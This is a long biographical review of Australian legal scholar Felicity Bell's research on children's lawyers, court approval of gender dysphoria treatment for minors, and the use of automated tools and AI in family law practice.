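# Felicity Bell: from family law to research on technology in legal practice and the courts

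## Legal training and first studies of how children are heard, to 2016

Felicity Bell is an Australian legal scholar at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney and deputy director of its Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession. She began in family law, with research on how children take part in court cases about their own care, and after moving to UNSW she turned to artificial intelligence and other technology in legal practice and the courts. Her early studies largely examined what lawyers did with a loosely defined duty and how they justified it. Those questions also apply to lawyers who have a new tool and few rules for using it. The Law Society of NSW's *Dr Felicity Bell* (2020), a short biography from the professional body for solicitors in New South Wales, lists lawyers' ethics and daily work alongside AI among her main interests. According to the same biography, judges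 of the Family Court of Australia have cited her work.

Bell has a combined arts and law degree with first-class honours from the University of Melbourne and a doctorate from the University of Sydney, according to UNSW's *Dr Felicity Bell*. She was a lecturer at the University of Wollongong in early 2016, when her main study of children's lawyers appeared. She has taught family law, property law and legal ethics, and was the lawyer member of Wollongong's human research ethics committee, according to an earlier biography, the Law Society of NSW's *Dr Felicity Bell*. By 2015 she was also writing about who decides on a child's medical treatment.

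### How a child's views reach an Australian judge

Most separating parents in Australia work out the arrangements for their children themselves. Those who cannot may end up in a family court, where most cases still settle. Graham and Cashmore (2018), in *In the Family Court, children say they want the process explained*, put the share that a judge has to decide at about 7%. These are private disputes between parents or other carers; child protection cases go to separate state courts.

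Under the Family Law Act 1975, the judge must treat the child's best interests as the paramount consideration and weigh a list of factors, including any views the child has expressed. Nobody may require a child to express a view. According to ByLawyers, which publishes guides for practitioners, amendments that took effect on 6 May 2024 shortened the list, shifted the emphasis to safety and repealed a presumption of equal shared parental responsibility.

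Australian judges rarely meet the child. Beckhouse (2016), in *Laying the guideposts for participatory practice*, described the two people judges usually rely on instead. One is an expert, often a psychologist or social worker, who assesses the family and writes a report for the court. The other is an Independent Children's Lawyer (ICL), whom the court appoints to represent the child's best interests.

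An Independent Children's Lawyer (ICL) need not follow the child's instructions, though the title can suggest otherwise. The ICL forms an independent view, based on the evidence, of what would be best for the child and may argue for it in court. The ICL must also tell the judge the child's own views, even if the ICL disagrees with them. For example, if a twelve-year-old wants to live with her father, the ICL must tell the judge but may still argue that she should live with her mother.

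Independent children's lawyers (ICLs) became much more common in the years before Bell's research. Courts ordered an ICL in about a fifth of parenting applications in 2004–05 and about a third in 2008–09, according to *The role and efficacy of Independent Children's Lawyers*, a summary of a national study by the Australian Institute of Family Studies (AIFS). State legal aid commissions employ some ICLs and pay private lawyers to do the rest of the work. Under national guidelines at the time, an ICL was expected to meet any child of school age, except in unusual circumstances or where there were practical obstacles such as distance, but the decision was left to the lawyer. Of the 149 ICLs AIFS surveyed, 35% said they had often or always had direct contact with the children in their last three cases, 54% said rarely or sometimes, and 8% said never.

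### Children in mediation

Bell's earliest published work on children's participation was about child-inclusive mediation for parents trying to avoid going before a judge. In this kind of mediation, a specialist talks with the children separately and reports back to the parents and the mediator. Bell wrote the work with J. Single and with Judy Cashmore and Patrick Parkinson, whose 2008 book was about the voice of the child in family disputes.

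In *Outcomes of child-inclusive mediation* (2013), Bell, Cashmore and colleagues compared 14 parents who had used this process with 19 who had used ordinary mediation. All had attended Family Relationship Centres in communities with low to average incomes and education. Five of the 14 said mediation had helped them resolve some or all of their issues, compared with 13 of the 19 who had used ordinary mediation. Four of the 14 thought it had improved their relationship with the other parent, compared with 11 of the 19.

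The numbers are far too small to show that bringing the children in made matters worse, although the results were less favourable when they were included. If three more of the 14 parents had answered favourably, the share reporting some resolution would have risen from 36% to 57%. Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small counts, gives the probability of such gaps arising by chance if the two kinds of mediation worked equally well. A gap at least as large as the one on resolving issues would occur about 9 times in 100, and one at least as large as the gap on relationships about 16 times in 100.

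The two groups also differed before mediation began, since parents were not assigned to them at random. *Choosing child-inclusive mediation* (Bell, Cashmore and colleagues, 2012), a companion article, reported that most of the comparison parents had never had the option, sometimes because no local service offered it and sometimes because their children were too young. Most of these parents would have chosen it if they could.

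Across both groups, the level of acrimony, conflict and cooperation between parents best predicted whether they resolved their dispute. That could explain the gap, because parents who can barely speak to each other will struggle in any mediation. If the group of 14 happened to contain more of them, it would have done worse whatever the specialist said to the children. Bell and colleagues concluded only that child-inclusive mediation had not proved more beneficial on these two measures.

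Both measures concern the parents, who had wanted more from the process than to settle the dispute. Some had hoped that the child would benefit from talking to someone, or wanted to know how the child was feeling. Others wanted an independent person to check that the child was telling everyone the same thing, or hoped that the other parent would finally listen. Parents generally spoke well of the child consultant, but some were disappointed because the process had raised expectations that it did not meet. Bell and colleagues concluded that services should explain clearly to parents what child-inclusive mediation is for.

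### Forty children's lawyers

Uncertainty about the purpose of talking to a child is also the main theme of Bell's larger study, *Meetings between children's lawyers and children involved in private family law disputes* (2016). Between September 2010 and July 2012, she recorded interviews with 40 independent children's lawyers (25 in New South Wales, ten in Victoria and five in Tasmania). This may well have been her doctoral research, since the University of Sydney's ethics committee approved the project and she took her doctorate there, though she does not describe it that way in the article.

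The 25 women and 15 men Bell interviewed had been solicitors for an average of 19 years and independent children's lawyers for an average of more than ten, and 28 of them practised only family law. Bell let the interviews range around set topics, transcribed them with the hesitations left in, and sorted passages by subject in NVivo, a program for analysing text. She then picked six interviews at random and coded them line by line, looking at both what the lawyers described and how they described it, and searched the other transcripts for the themes she had found. She also gave simple counts throughout so that readers would not mistake a striking quotation for a common opinion.

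The three states were atypical. AIFS found that 54% of ICLs in Victoria and 39% in New South Wales had frequent direct contact with children, compared with 27% in South Australia and 12% in Queensland. In an earlier survey for the family courts, which Bell cites, only 6% of ICLs in New South Wales and 4% in Victoria said that they did not routinely meet children. These figures are hard to reconcile with those from AIFS, but both surveys found that contact with children was much more common in these two states than in South Australia and Queensland. Bell was therefore studying places where meeting the child was already accepted practice, and none of her interviewees said that they would never do it.

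Even so, the lawyers disagreed about how old children had to be before they would meet them. Half would meet children who were at school or at least 5. Eight would meet children as young as 3 or 4, and four preferred to meet every child. Seven would meet only older children, typically from 7 or 8, though at least one set the minimum as high as 10 or 12. The guidelines used the term "school age", but none of the lawyers who used that threshold gave the guidelines as the reason. All of them justified their own cut-off by what children can understand.

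Their own stories did not always support this view. One lawyer who thought that very young children "really don't understand" had once seen a five-year-old only because his siblings were coming. She asked what he would like her to tell the judge, and he answered that he wanted his parents "to stop being silly and stop fighting". Other lawyers described teenagers who mumbled and small children who listened closely. Several of the seven lawyers with the highest age limits found meeting children difficult or uncomfortable, which suggests that some limits depended as much on the lawyer as on the child.

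Practice also varied by state. In New South Wales, 22 of the 25 ICLs described several meetings as normal, including a last one to explain the outcome. Two of the five in Tasmania and none of the ten in Victoria said the same. The Tasmanian group is tiny, but the difference between New South Wales and Victoria is too large to explain by chance. The same guidelines applied in both states, and Bell attributed the difference to local norms of practice.

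Much of the disagreement was about what a meeting was for. A lawyer cannot give evidence in a case that he or she is arguing, so an ICL who wanted to testify about what a child had said would have to withdraw and become a witness. Some lawyers concluded that there was little point in asking, since an expert would interview the child and write a report that the court could use. Bell thought this too narrow. She cites an AIFS count in which roughly a fifth of cases with an ICL had no expert report. Where there is a report, the ICL has to test it, which is easier for someone who has met the child. A meeting also lets the child ask questions. One child wanted to know whether a court order really stopped them seeing a parent, and another had heard a different explanation of "substantial attendance" from each parent.

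The lawyers were just as divided about whether they could promise children confidentiality. Fifteen told children that the conversation was confidential unless there was a safety concern, and 14 of those 15 worked in New South Wales. Six stressed that it was not confidential. A child's decision about how much to say could therefore depend on how their lawyer explained confidentiality.

The lawyers were more united in insisting that they did not interpret children's behaviour, which they regarded as a job for psychologists. But Bell found in the transcripts that eleven of those who said they lacked this skill also gave examples of using it. Of the 40 lawyers, 23 said they could tell when a parent had pressured or manipulated a child, which requires a difficult judgment about the child's language and manner. Bell did not think that lawyers could avoid interpretation altogether, or that it was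 necessarily bad.

Bell saw no harm in discretion itself, because a lawyer who is free of rigid age rules can treat each child as an individual, but she objected to lawyers who followed the same personal habit with every child. Such a habit can be self-reinforcing, because a lawyer who expects nothing from a meeting makes little effort to put the child at ease, learns nothing, and concludes that meetings are pointless. The guidelines told lawyers to meet children but did not explain why, and Bell concluded that practice would change only if lawyers changed their views about children and the purpose of meeting them.

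The lawyers' beliefs and habits went together in the interviews, but these were held at a single point in time, so they cannot show that changing the beliefs would change the habits. Some of the evidence points the other way. Several reluctant lawyers met children anyway because they feared that a judge would ask whether they had. Bell also had only the lawyers' own accounts of the meetings, and she warned that people who agreed to talk to her probably had a more favourable view of the work than those who did not.

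In a companion article, *Barriers to empowering children in private family law proceedings*, Bell (2016) examined why lawyers hesitate to involve children. She found that lawyers' ideas about childhood shaped both whether they thought a child should take part and how they interpreted the child's views. She also wrote that even lawyers who want to empower children face real hurdles.

### The children's side, and the duty to meet them

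The interviews did not include children's perspectives, which Bell helped to supply through a project that the Centre for Children and Young People at Southern Cross University ran with Legal Aid NSW, the state's legal aid commission. She began with a discussion paper in *Facilitating the Participation of Children in Family Law Processes* that reviewed existing research (Bell, 2015). Beckhouse, who ran family law services at Legal Aid NSW and was herself an ICL, drew on it for the point that lawyers lacked practical guidance on involving children. She also quoted Bell's warning that failing even to meet a child "may further silence and disempower children".

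Anderson, Graham and colleagues (2016), including Bell, then surveyed 54 children and young people aged 7 to 16 who had dealt with ICLs through Legal Aid NSW, in *Independent children's lawyers*. Graham and Cashmore later described what mattered most to them: understanding what the ICL was for, being able to trust and reach that person, knowing who would learn what they said, and having a say in what the ICL told the court. They added that most children do not want responsibility for the decision. The survey covered only one state's legal aid clients, so its results cannot be generalised to all children with an ICL. Still, the children wanted a clear account of confidentiality, the issue on which the lawyers Bell studied had differed most. Bell and the team used the results to write a manual for ICLs, Graham, Cashmore and colleagues (2017), in *Family law*.

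Beckhouse took seriously the reasons some lawyers had for avoiding meetings with children. A child in a case about abuse may already have talked to police, doctors, teachers and social workers, and another interview could add to the distress. A clumsy conversation might also contaminate evidence for a criminal trial. Asking for a child's views can also feel like asking the child to choose a parent. Beckhouse replied that ICLs now routinely dealt with serious allegations, so an exception for "exceptional circumstances" could cover much of their work. She wanted lawmakers to consider a statutory duty to meet children, like New Zealand's.

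The *Family Law Amendment Act 2023*, which took effect on 6 May 2024, requires an ICL to meet the child and give the child an opportunity to express views, though not necessarily on the same occasion. The duty does not apply if the child is under five, if the child does not want to meet or express a view, or if there are exceptional circumstances, such as a risk of harm that cannot be safely managed. The ICL no longer makes the final decision about exceptional circumstances. Before making final orders, the judge must decide whether they exist and, if they do not, must order the ICL to carry out the duty. The national ICL website's fact sheet *Family Law Amendment Act 2023* (2024) explains that the harm has to come from the meeting or the request for views itself, so a history of family violence is not enough. It also lists the manual that Bell co-wrote among the resources for ICLs.

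The change was modest for New South Wales. Legal Aid NSW already required its ICLs to meet children, according to *Family Law Act reforms an important moment for ICLs*, an article in the state Law Society's journal, LSJ, and the main gain was national consistency. The new law sets the minimum age at which the duty applies, a matter on which Bell's interviewees had differed. It leaves the number, timing and form of meetings to the lawyer, so an ICL in Victoria may still see a child once where one in Sydney would do so several times. The current guidelines of the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia (2024) are more specific about what meetings should cover. The ICL should explain the role and its limits, what "best interests" means, how the court will consider the child's views and which information the ICL may have to share.

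A lack of funding may limit what the duty achieves. National Legal Aid's *Independent Children's Lawyer Program at Crisis Point* reported that demand for ICLs in New South Wales initially rose by almost 50% after the 2024 changes, when few lawyers were available to take the work. In 2025 researchers at Southern Cross University reported on interviews with 41 people aged 10 to 19 about their experience of the family courts in three states and the Australian Capital Territory. Some felt heard by the professionals, but many described feeling silenced.

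## Who decides on a child's medical treatment, 2015 to 2025

In 2015, while a lecturer at Wollongong, Bell wrote about families who had to go to court for approval of hormone treatment for a young person with gender dysphoria, even when the young person, the parents and the doctors all wanted it. *Children with Gender Dysphoria and the Jurisdiction of the Family Court* (Bell, 2015) argued that a judge's approval should not be required in these cases. In Bell's view, the Family Court had misread the High Court decision it relied on, and the court process was itself harmful.

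Gender dysphoria is the distress a person feels when their gender identity does not match their sex at birth. Adolescents are treated in stages, which the parties to the Family Court of Australia's *Re Kelvin* (2017) later described in an agreed statement of facts. Stage 1 suppresses puberty with injected drugs, ideally starting between the ages of about 9 and 12, and its effects are reversible if it lasts no more than three or four years. Stage 2 uses oestrogen or testosterone to develop the physical characteristics of the gender the young person identifies with. Some of its effects, such as breast growth or a deeper voice, are permanent, and it may cause infertility. Surgery is a third stage, which was not Bell's subject.

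### From sterilisation to hormones

Medical treatment without consent is ordinarily an assault, and parents usually consent on a child's behalf. Their power to do so shrinks as the child matures. A child with enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what a treatment involves can consent alone. Lawyers call this Gillick competence, after an English case of 1985. There is no fixed age at which a child reaches it.

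Australian law adopted the test from the High Court of Australia's decision in *Marion's Case* (1992). Marion was 14 and had an intellectual disability, severe deafness and epilepsy. Her parents wanted her uterus and ovaries removed to prevent pregnancy and menstruation and to stabilise her hormones, and they asked whether they could consent to the operation themselves. The four judges who wrote the main judgment held that the parents could not, and that the operation needed court authorisation.

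The judges singled out Marion's operation because there was a significant risk of a wrong decision about her capacity or her best interests, and because the consequences of a mistake would be grave. People often misjudge what disabled children understand, doctors may treat a social question as a medical one, and parents who carry the burden of care have interests of their own. The judges did not object to irreversible surgery as such, and pointed out that parents can consent to an appendectomy, which is also invasive and irreversible. They conceded that court was too expensive for most parents and often unsuited to such decisions, and they called for legislation.

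As an exception, the judges said parents could still approve sterilisation that was a by-product of surgery for "some malfunction or disease". They hesitated to call this a distinction between therapeutic and non-therapeutic treatment, because the terms were so uncertain, but said they had to draw it. Much of the later argument is about whether hormone treatment counts as therapeutic.

In *Re Alex* (2004), the Family Court applied this reasoning to a 13-year-old in state care who was born female and had identified as male from a young age. Chief Justice Nicholson doubted that anyone of 13 could fully understand a change of sex. He also held that Alex's guardian could not consent, because the treatment was not for a disease or malfunction. Bell recounts that he thought people like Alex would probably find the word "disease" offensive. But because he declined to call Alex ill, the treatment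 counted as non-therapeutic and a judge had to decide. He then approved both stages together, since Alex saw them as a single plan and a second hearing would have caused him anxiety.

Judges authorised treatment in all of the few cases that followed, but families found it hard to challenge the requirement for court authorisation. In *Re Bernadette*, the parties argued that parents already had the power to consent. The judge let treatment begin after a hearing in November 2007 but did not give his reasons until January 2010, the month Bernadette turned 18. The appeal failed because she was by then an adult.

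The next challenge, *Re Jamie* (2013) in the Family Court of Australia, was more successful. Jamie, a transgender girl, was 10 when her parents obtained approval for stage 1, and they appealed, arguing that they had never needed it. Three appeal judges accepted that both stages were therapeutic and that parents could consent to stage 1. They still required court authorisation for stage 2 unless the child was Gillick competent, and they held that only a court could decide this, so a family had to apply either way. Chief Justice Bryant reached this conclusion "with some reluctance" and thought it harsh on parents, but she considered herself bound by *Marion's Case*. Jamie had to return to court, where a judge found her competent at 15, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Family Court finds 15 year old "Jamie" competent to make own decision*.

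### Bell's two arguments

Bell argued that under *Marion's Case*, parents can consent to a treatment if it is therapeutic, and questions about risk and gravity do not arise. The judges in *Re Jamie* had found the treatment therapeutic but asked those questions anyway. She also argued that because both stages treat the same condition, stage 2 must be therapeutic if stage 1 is.

Justice Finn, one of the judges in *Re Jamie*, separated the two stages of treatment because stage 2 was irreversible, and she thought a court should weigh its benefits against its risks. She relied on Justice Brennan's dissent in *Marion's Case*, which defined treatment as therapeutic only if it was proportionate to its purpose. Bell replied that Brennan had used proportionality to decide whether a treatment was therapeutic. Once a treatment passed that test, a court had nothing left to weigh, and Brennan himself had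 said it could not be right to make parents get a court's leave for it. Bell conceded that someone might use his words to argue that stage 2 was disproportionate and therefore not therapeutic, but the judges in *Re Jamie* had not found that.

She also thought they had overlooked that puberty is irreversible. A transgender girl whose voice breaks while she waits for treatment cannot reverse the change. The High Court had worried about misjudging the capacity of children with intellectual disabilities, and had assumed that Marion would never be able to decide for herself. But most adolescents with gender dysphoria come closer to competence every year.

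Bell's reading fits the main judgment in *Marion's Case* well, since the judges twice excluded surgery for disease from what they were deciding. But it is less secure than she suggested, because the same judges called the dividing line unclear and Justice Deane thought it might be "all but meaningless" for psychiatric illness. In *Re Sam and Terry*, published the same day as *Re Jamie*, Justice Murphy concluded that a court should consider a treatment's purpose and consequences together. He also gave a reason for involving a judge that applies well beyond disability: what parents, doctors or even a mature child want now may conflict with the child's long-term interests, and someone has to weigh them all.

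Bell's second argument was that the safeguard burdened families and protected nobody. Doctors at a Melbourne clinic had reported that some families gave up on hormone treatment because of the cost and stress of applying. They also suggested that a young person who had watched their parents go through this might later be reluctant to voice doubts about the treatment. Nobody argued against treatment at the hearings. Even the independent children's lawyers had always supported it, and Bell knew of no reported case in which a judge had refused it. She also argued that singling out this treatment did symbolic harm by reinforcing the idea that these young people's identities were abnormal and needed regulating.

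The agreed facts in *Re Kelvin* support her on cost. A 2016 study by Fiona Kelly found that 12 families had spent $8,000 to $30,000 on court proceedings and waited an average of eight months between starting the process and starting treatment. Little of that delay came from the court, which took an average of 26 days to deal with an application in the 39 cases that recorded a filing date. Between July 2013 and August 2017, the court allowed treatment in 62 of 63 cases. In the remaining case, the applicant was a month short of 18 and the evidence did not establish competence.

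The hearings may have been useful even though judges approved almost every application, because doctors and families who expected to face a judge may have brought only strong cases. The majority in *Re Kelvin* accepted that the requirement might have had this effect. Bell concluded that the court's role was causing further distress and harm, and she cited high rates of suicidal thoughts among these young people. Those thoughts had many possible causes, so it is unclear how much of the distress came from going to court.

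She also cited a follow-up study in which all 70 young people who took puberty blockers went on to hormones, as evidence that the two stages were one decision. That finding could instead support more scrutiny at the beginning, because if almost everyone who starts stage 1 continues, starting it is a weightier decision than the word "reversible" suggests.

Bell's proposal applied only where everyone agreed. If parents disagreed about treatment, or people disputed the diagnosis, she accepted that a court might have to decide, as it does with other major questions in a child's life. She also did not think hormones were right for every child who did not conform to gender norms. Others had already objected to the requirement, including in *Australian children living with gender dysphoria* (2014), an article in the *Journal of Law and Medicine*.

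In *Harsh bound*, Georgina Dimopoulos criticised *Re Jamie* from the standpoint of the child's own right to make private decisions. She objected that the judges had treated Jamie as a pathological case, concentrated on what parents may do and been selective about children's rights. Some of this also applies to Bell's article. Bell's first argument works only if dysphoria counts as a disorder that doctors treat, and she wanted children, parents and doctors to decide together. She knew that many transgender people rejected the medical model but set that debate aside as outside her subject. In her conclusion she came closer to Dimopoulos, arguing that the right to personal inviolability should include control over one's own body, and so access to treatment as well as protection from it.

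### *Re Kelvin*

Kelvin was a 17-year-old transgender boy whose parents both supported stage 2 treatment. A judge found him competent and then referred the legal questions to a bench of five. On 30 November 2017 all five held that a family in his position no longer needed court approval for the treatment or a court finding of competence. They also agreed that parents could consent for a child who was not competent. The judges split three to two on the reasons for their conclusions.

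Justices Thackray, Strickland and Murphy relied on changes in medical knowledge. The judges in *Re Jamie* had heard the appeal in 2012, when the standard psychiatric manual still listed a "gender identity disorder". The edition of May 2013 replaced this with a diagnosis that focused on distress. Specialists had since developed Australian standards of care, and doctors knew more about the risks of withholding treatment. The Royal Children's Hospital in Melbourne reported that 96% of the patients it had diagnosed still identified as transgender or gender diverse in late adolescence. The three judges concluded that the risks of stage 2 no longer outweighed its benefits, provided that doctors made a proper assessment and followed best practice. Strickland, who had sat on *Re Jamie*, and Murphy, who had decided *Re Sam and Terry*, were departing from positions they had taken in 2013.

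The majority agreed with part of Bell's case, holding that *Marion's Case* did not require court approval for stage 2, though they thought it strongly suggested that treatments other than sterilisation might need approval. Five parties, including the Commonwealth Attorney-General, asked the court to declare *Re Jamie* "plainly wrong". The majority declined because the facts had changed and they did not need to find a legal error.

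Justices Ainslie-Wallace and Ryan called *Re Jamie* plainly wrong. They worried that a later court might otherwise use it to justify intervening in other therapeutic treatment. Bell's article is one of two academic articles on the judgment's list of authorities, and only these two judges cite it. They cite it twice, both times for the page on which she explains what Justice Brennan meant by proportionality. They agreed with her that proportionality helps to define therapeutic treatment and is not a separate factor to weigh against it afterwards.

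The article influenced how two judges reasoned about one step in the argument, but it did not cause the result. The majority reached the same answer without citing it, and several parties had argued the misreading point directly. The two judges did not rest their decision on Bell's claim that the process caused harm, and the majority expressly ignored the figures on cost and delay as irrelevant to the legal questions.

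The two grounds could lead to different results in future. If the requirement ended because medical knowledge had improved, new evidence of serious risk could be a reason to bring it back. The evidence in *Re Kelvin* was also limited. The 96% came from one clinic, no longitudinal study was available, and the parties had agreed the facts rather than testing them at trial. New findings are less likely to undermine Bell's ground, but they still could, because Brennan regarded proportionality as a question of medical fact.

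The head of the New South Wales department responsible for child protection was the only party to argue for keeping court authorisation of stage 2. The majority did not decide what should happen to children in state care, or to families where someone objects.

### When a parent objects

In the Family Court of Australia's *Re Imogen* (2020), a 16-year-old already on puberty blockers wanted to start stage 2 treatment. Her father supported her, but her mother disputed the diagnosis and her daughter's competence to consent. QLS Proctor's *Children medical procedures gender dysphoria adolescent found to be Gillick competent* (2020) reports that Justice Watts held that an application to the court is required if a parent or doctor disputes the young person's competence, the diagnosis or the treatment. He authorised the treatment.

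In *Re Imogen (No 6)*, a note for the New South Wales Law Society's journal, Bell (2020) explained that in earlier cases the parents had supported treatment or at least not actively opposed it. She set out the most important consequence for practitioners, which is that even a young person who can consent cannot start stage 2 over an objection until a court has decided what is in their best interests. Doctors therefore have to find out whether the parents consent before starting treatment, according to *Role of the Family Court in the treatment of gender dysphoric adolescents* in Bar News.

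This is hard to reconcile with the ordinary rule, which Bell set out in the same note, that parental consent has no role once a child is competent. *Parental consent and the treatment of transgender youth*, in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, objected that the Gillick principle exists to protect mature minors whose parents may be unsupportive, and that the ruling made transgender young people a special case. Bell's 2015 article had left disagreements to the courts without saying whether a competent child's decision should prevail over a parent's objection.

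By July 2025 the disputes had become harder. Bell (2025) wrote in *Global shifts, local impacts* that other countries' bans on puberty blockers for minors had influenced the Australian debate and that courts were struggling with contested and politicised expert evidence. The basic rules had not changed. Parents could consent to stage 1, and a young person could start stage 2 without court approval if they consented, their doctors agreed that they were competent and their parents did not object.

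Bell described the outcome of a recent case, *Re Devin*, as unprecedented. Devin was 12, and his mother supported puberty blockers while his father worried about their long-term effects, according to Conrad Curry Law's *Understanding the Risks in Transgender Medical Care for Children*. *All options open*, from Gender Clinic News, a newsletter critical of such treatment, reported that Justice Strum found that Devin did not have gender dysphoria, prohibited the treatment and gave the father sole parental responsibility. In Bell's summary, the court found that one parent's attempts to transition a young child posed an unacceptable risk of harm. Ten years earlier, she had doubted that a judge could protect anyone when all the evidence supported the same conclusion, and had cited a growing medical consensus as a reason for courts to withdraw. But the parents in *Re Devin* disagreed about the diagnosis,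 and she had always thought courts should decide that kind of dispute.

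## The move to UNSW and research on lawyers' use of technology, 2018 to 2021

Bell's research on technology began with an inquiry into the future of legal work that the Law Society of NSW set up in 2016. In March 2017 it reported that practices were increasingly interested in legal technology but that lawyers' understanding of it was uneven. That November the Law Society agreed to pay UNSW $250,000 a year for five years to research the questions the inquiry had raised, according to UNSW's *New innovation and technology hub to tackle the future of law* (2017). The research programme kept the inquiry's name, Future of Law and Innovation in the Profession, and became known as the FLIP stream.

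Its brief covered AI in legal practice, technology for people who cannot afford a lawyer, alternatives to hourly billing, and "unbundling", in which a client pays a lawyer for only part of a job. The researchers studied one main topic a year, starting with AI in 2018 and change leadership in 2019, according to the Law Society of NSW's *UNSW collaboration*. They wrote academic articles and short introductions for solicitors, called primers. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, was paying for research on whether software would take over their work. The researchers concluded that lawyers would still be needed, and the funding is a reason to look closely at their arguments.

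Michael Legg, a UNSW professor who had sat on the committee behind the inquiry, directed the stream. He works on civil litigation, online courts and innovation in the profession, according to the Law Society of NSW's *Professor Michael Legg* (2021). His deputy was Justine Rogers, who runs UNSW's core course in legal ethics, according to the conference biography *Dr Justine Rogers*. Bell joined them as a full-time research fellow, probably between November 2017, when UNSW announced the programme, and June 2018, when she and Legg published an article in the Law Society of NSW's journal about companies bringing legal work in-house. She was still a research fellow in October 2021 and later became a senior research fellow, a post the UNSW Allens Hub lists among her former positions.

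### Automating family law

In *Family Law, Access to Justice, and Automation* (2019), Bell examined technology in her earlier field, family law. She asked which parts of a family lawyer's work software could do, and who would benefit. She used "AI" broadly to mean automated systems that can do part of a complex task in place of a lawyer. Some of these systems follow rules that people have written, as in a questionnaire that chooses each question based on the previous answer. Others use machine learning, which finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new ones.

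The case for automation rested on cost and delay. Many separating people do not qualify for legal aid but cannot afford a lawyer. In 2017 a parliamentary committee had reported that families could wait up to 36 months after filing a case for the trial to start. The Canadian scholar Noel Semple had argued that software threatened family lawyers less than others, because clients in personal trouble want a human being and a good settlement often depends on knowing the local lawyers and judges. Bell agreed that clients needed human lawyers, but she expected cost and delay to push people towards software.

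She thought software suited simple and uncontested matters. It could direct people to reliable information, complete forms and prepare documents for a divorce that nobody opposed. New clients already answered questions online through Settify, an Australian product, so the lawyer had full instructions before the first meeting. Courts could use similar tools to sort cases by urgency and complexity. Software could also produce a first draft for a lawyer, police officer or support worker to check.

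Other work depended too much on the people involved. A family lawyer has to predict how a former partner will react to an offer as well as what a judge would order. A client may give up property because she is afraid, or because she wants to spare the children a dispute, and a calculation of her entitlements will not show which. The lawyer also has to consider the children, who are not parties to the case. A lawyer who hears about violence at home may realise that the client also has a migration problem or a claim for victims' compensation. Bell thought an automated system would miss these issues unless someone had programmed it to ask about them.

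### Dividing property with Split-Up

One of Bell's examples was Split-Up, which John Zeleznikow and Andrew Stranieri described in 1995. The program predicted how an Australian court would divide a couple's property. Family law experts first listed the factors that mattered. The developers then extracted values for 94 variables from decided cases and used them to train a neural network, a web of connected nodes that adjusts itself to match its examples. The network learned to imitate how judges had combined the factors, without programmed rules for weighing them, and could then estimate the result for a new couple. Zeleznikow wanted couples to use such estimates in negotiations and opposed full automation.

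A woman who gave up paid work for 15 years to raise children might be separating from a husband with large retirement savings. In the early 2000s, Parliament changed how courts treat retirement savings, so a program trained on older judgments could be badly wrong about her share. A program trained only on recent judgments would have fewer examples, a particular problem in a small jurisdiction like Australia. Either program would compare the couple only with people whose cases went to judgment, whereas an experienced lawyer also knows about cases that settled. About 40% of separating parents settle their property by discussion, and more than 40% of cases that reach trial settle before judgment.

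Gender raised a harder problem. Bell supposed that it would strongly predict past divisions of property, because men and women have earned different amounts. If the developers include gender, the program's advice may repeat that inequality, but if they leave it out, the program may still infer it from other facts, such as 15 years without a wage.

Even a program that predicted judges' decisions perfectly would not show that those decisions were fair. Nobody has data on which past divisions turned out well for the families. The only available measure is whether the couple went back to court, which Bell considered a poor one. Lawyers and judges also learn from past cases without this data, so her objection applies to anyone who treats a prediction as a fair outcome, whether or not they use a computer.

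The greater danger was how institutions might use the predictions. People might accept less than a court would have given them, or a legal aid office might refuse to fund a case because a program rated its chances as low. Such cases would never reach a judge who might have decided them differently, which would reinforce the old pattern. Bell's concern was topical because the Federal Court had publicised a project using IBM software to find the factors associated with property divisions.

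She was also wary of high accuracy figures. One research team had reported inferring the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy. But their program used finished judgments, in which the judges had already presented the facts in a way that supported their conclusions. A real forecast would have to use what the parties filed before the judgment.

### Who would use the tools

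Bell's best evidence of demand came from the Netherlands. From 2014 to 2017, separating couples there could pay €100 to use Rechtwijzer, an online platform that collected details of their lives and preferences, identified points of agreement and proposed solutions. Nearly 60% of users reportedly finalised an agreement. But it handled only about 700 divorces a year, by one estimate 1% of the national total and by another 2–3% of the market, and it closed after financial difficulties. The chairman of National Legal Aid, which had government money to develop an Australian platform, had said that up to 20% of family disputes could be resolved online. Bell found no basis for the figure and called it highly optimistic. She added that such a platform might mostly attract couples who would have gone to mediation anyway, and so keep few people out of court.

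Price was not the only obstacle to making a will. Americans have had cheap ways to write one without a lawyer for decades, first on paper, then with software and now online, yet the proportion who die without a will has not changed.

Bell's other detailed example was Ailira, an Australian program that helped victims of domestic violence keep a record of incidents and draft applications for protection orders. She doubted that drafting was the main obstacle for most victims, since many are afraid or under a partner's control, and in New South Wales the police make the vast majority of applications. A victim might also incriminate herself by typing in details that a lawyer would have left out. If the program succeeded, courts would have to hear the extra cases, so software that increases access to justice can also increase its total cost. Studies in New South Wales and Victoria had found that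 courts spent about three minutes on each application.

She also described a test of DoNotPay, a chatbot for challenging parking fines. Richard Moorhead, a British law professor, gave it the details of a fictitious fine, and the letter it produced contained a false statement he had not supplied.

Bell concluded that self-help tools could be useful but were not a proper substitute for family lawyers, especially for vulnerable clients and children. She feared a two-tier system in which people who could not afford a lawyer had to rely on software. But many of these people already had no lawyer, so for them the relevant comparison is between software and no help at all. Bell answered that those most likely to gain were people with simple affairs, no history of coercion and enough money to pay for the service. She also insisted that governments should not treat cheap tools as a replacement for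 funding courts and legal aid. She was reviewing other people's research and lacked the most important evidence for settling the dispute, a trial comparing people who used a tool with similar people who had no help.

Her account of the technology is now out of date. In 2019 legal software mostly followed a script or did one narrow task. A general-purpose chatbot in 2026 can take a story in ordinary language, ask follow-up questions and point out a compensation claim that the user never mentioned. This removes one of her reasons for thinking software inadequate. But better software does not give a court more than three minutes for an application or make the police believe a victim.

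The article appeared in *Technology and Civil Dispute Resolution*, a 2019 issue of the Macquarie Law Journal that Bell and Legg guest-edited. Other contributors wrote about online courts, arbitration by crowds of strangers using blockchain, and evidence from internet-connected devices.

### The AI-enhanced lawyer

Legg and Bell also wrote for lawyers who knew little about AI. In a 2019 primer for the Law Society, which Bell quotes in her family law article, they explained that an AI system either follows programmed steps or analyses a large amount of data to infer a probability, and is not really reasoning. This described the products of the time well and was a useful corrective when newspapers were predicting robot lawyers. It is a poor guide to later systems, which can carry out long pieces of legal analysis and drafting, whether or not one calls that reasoning.

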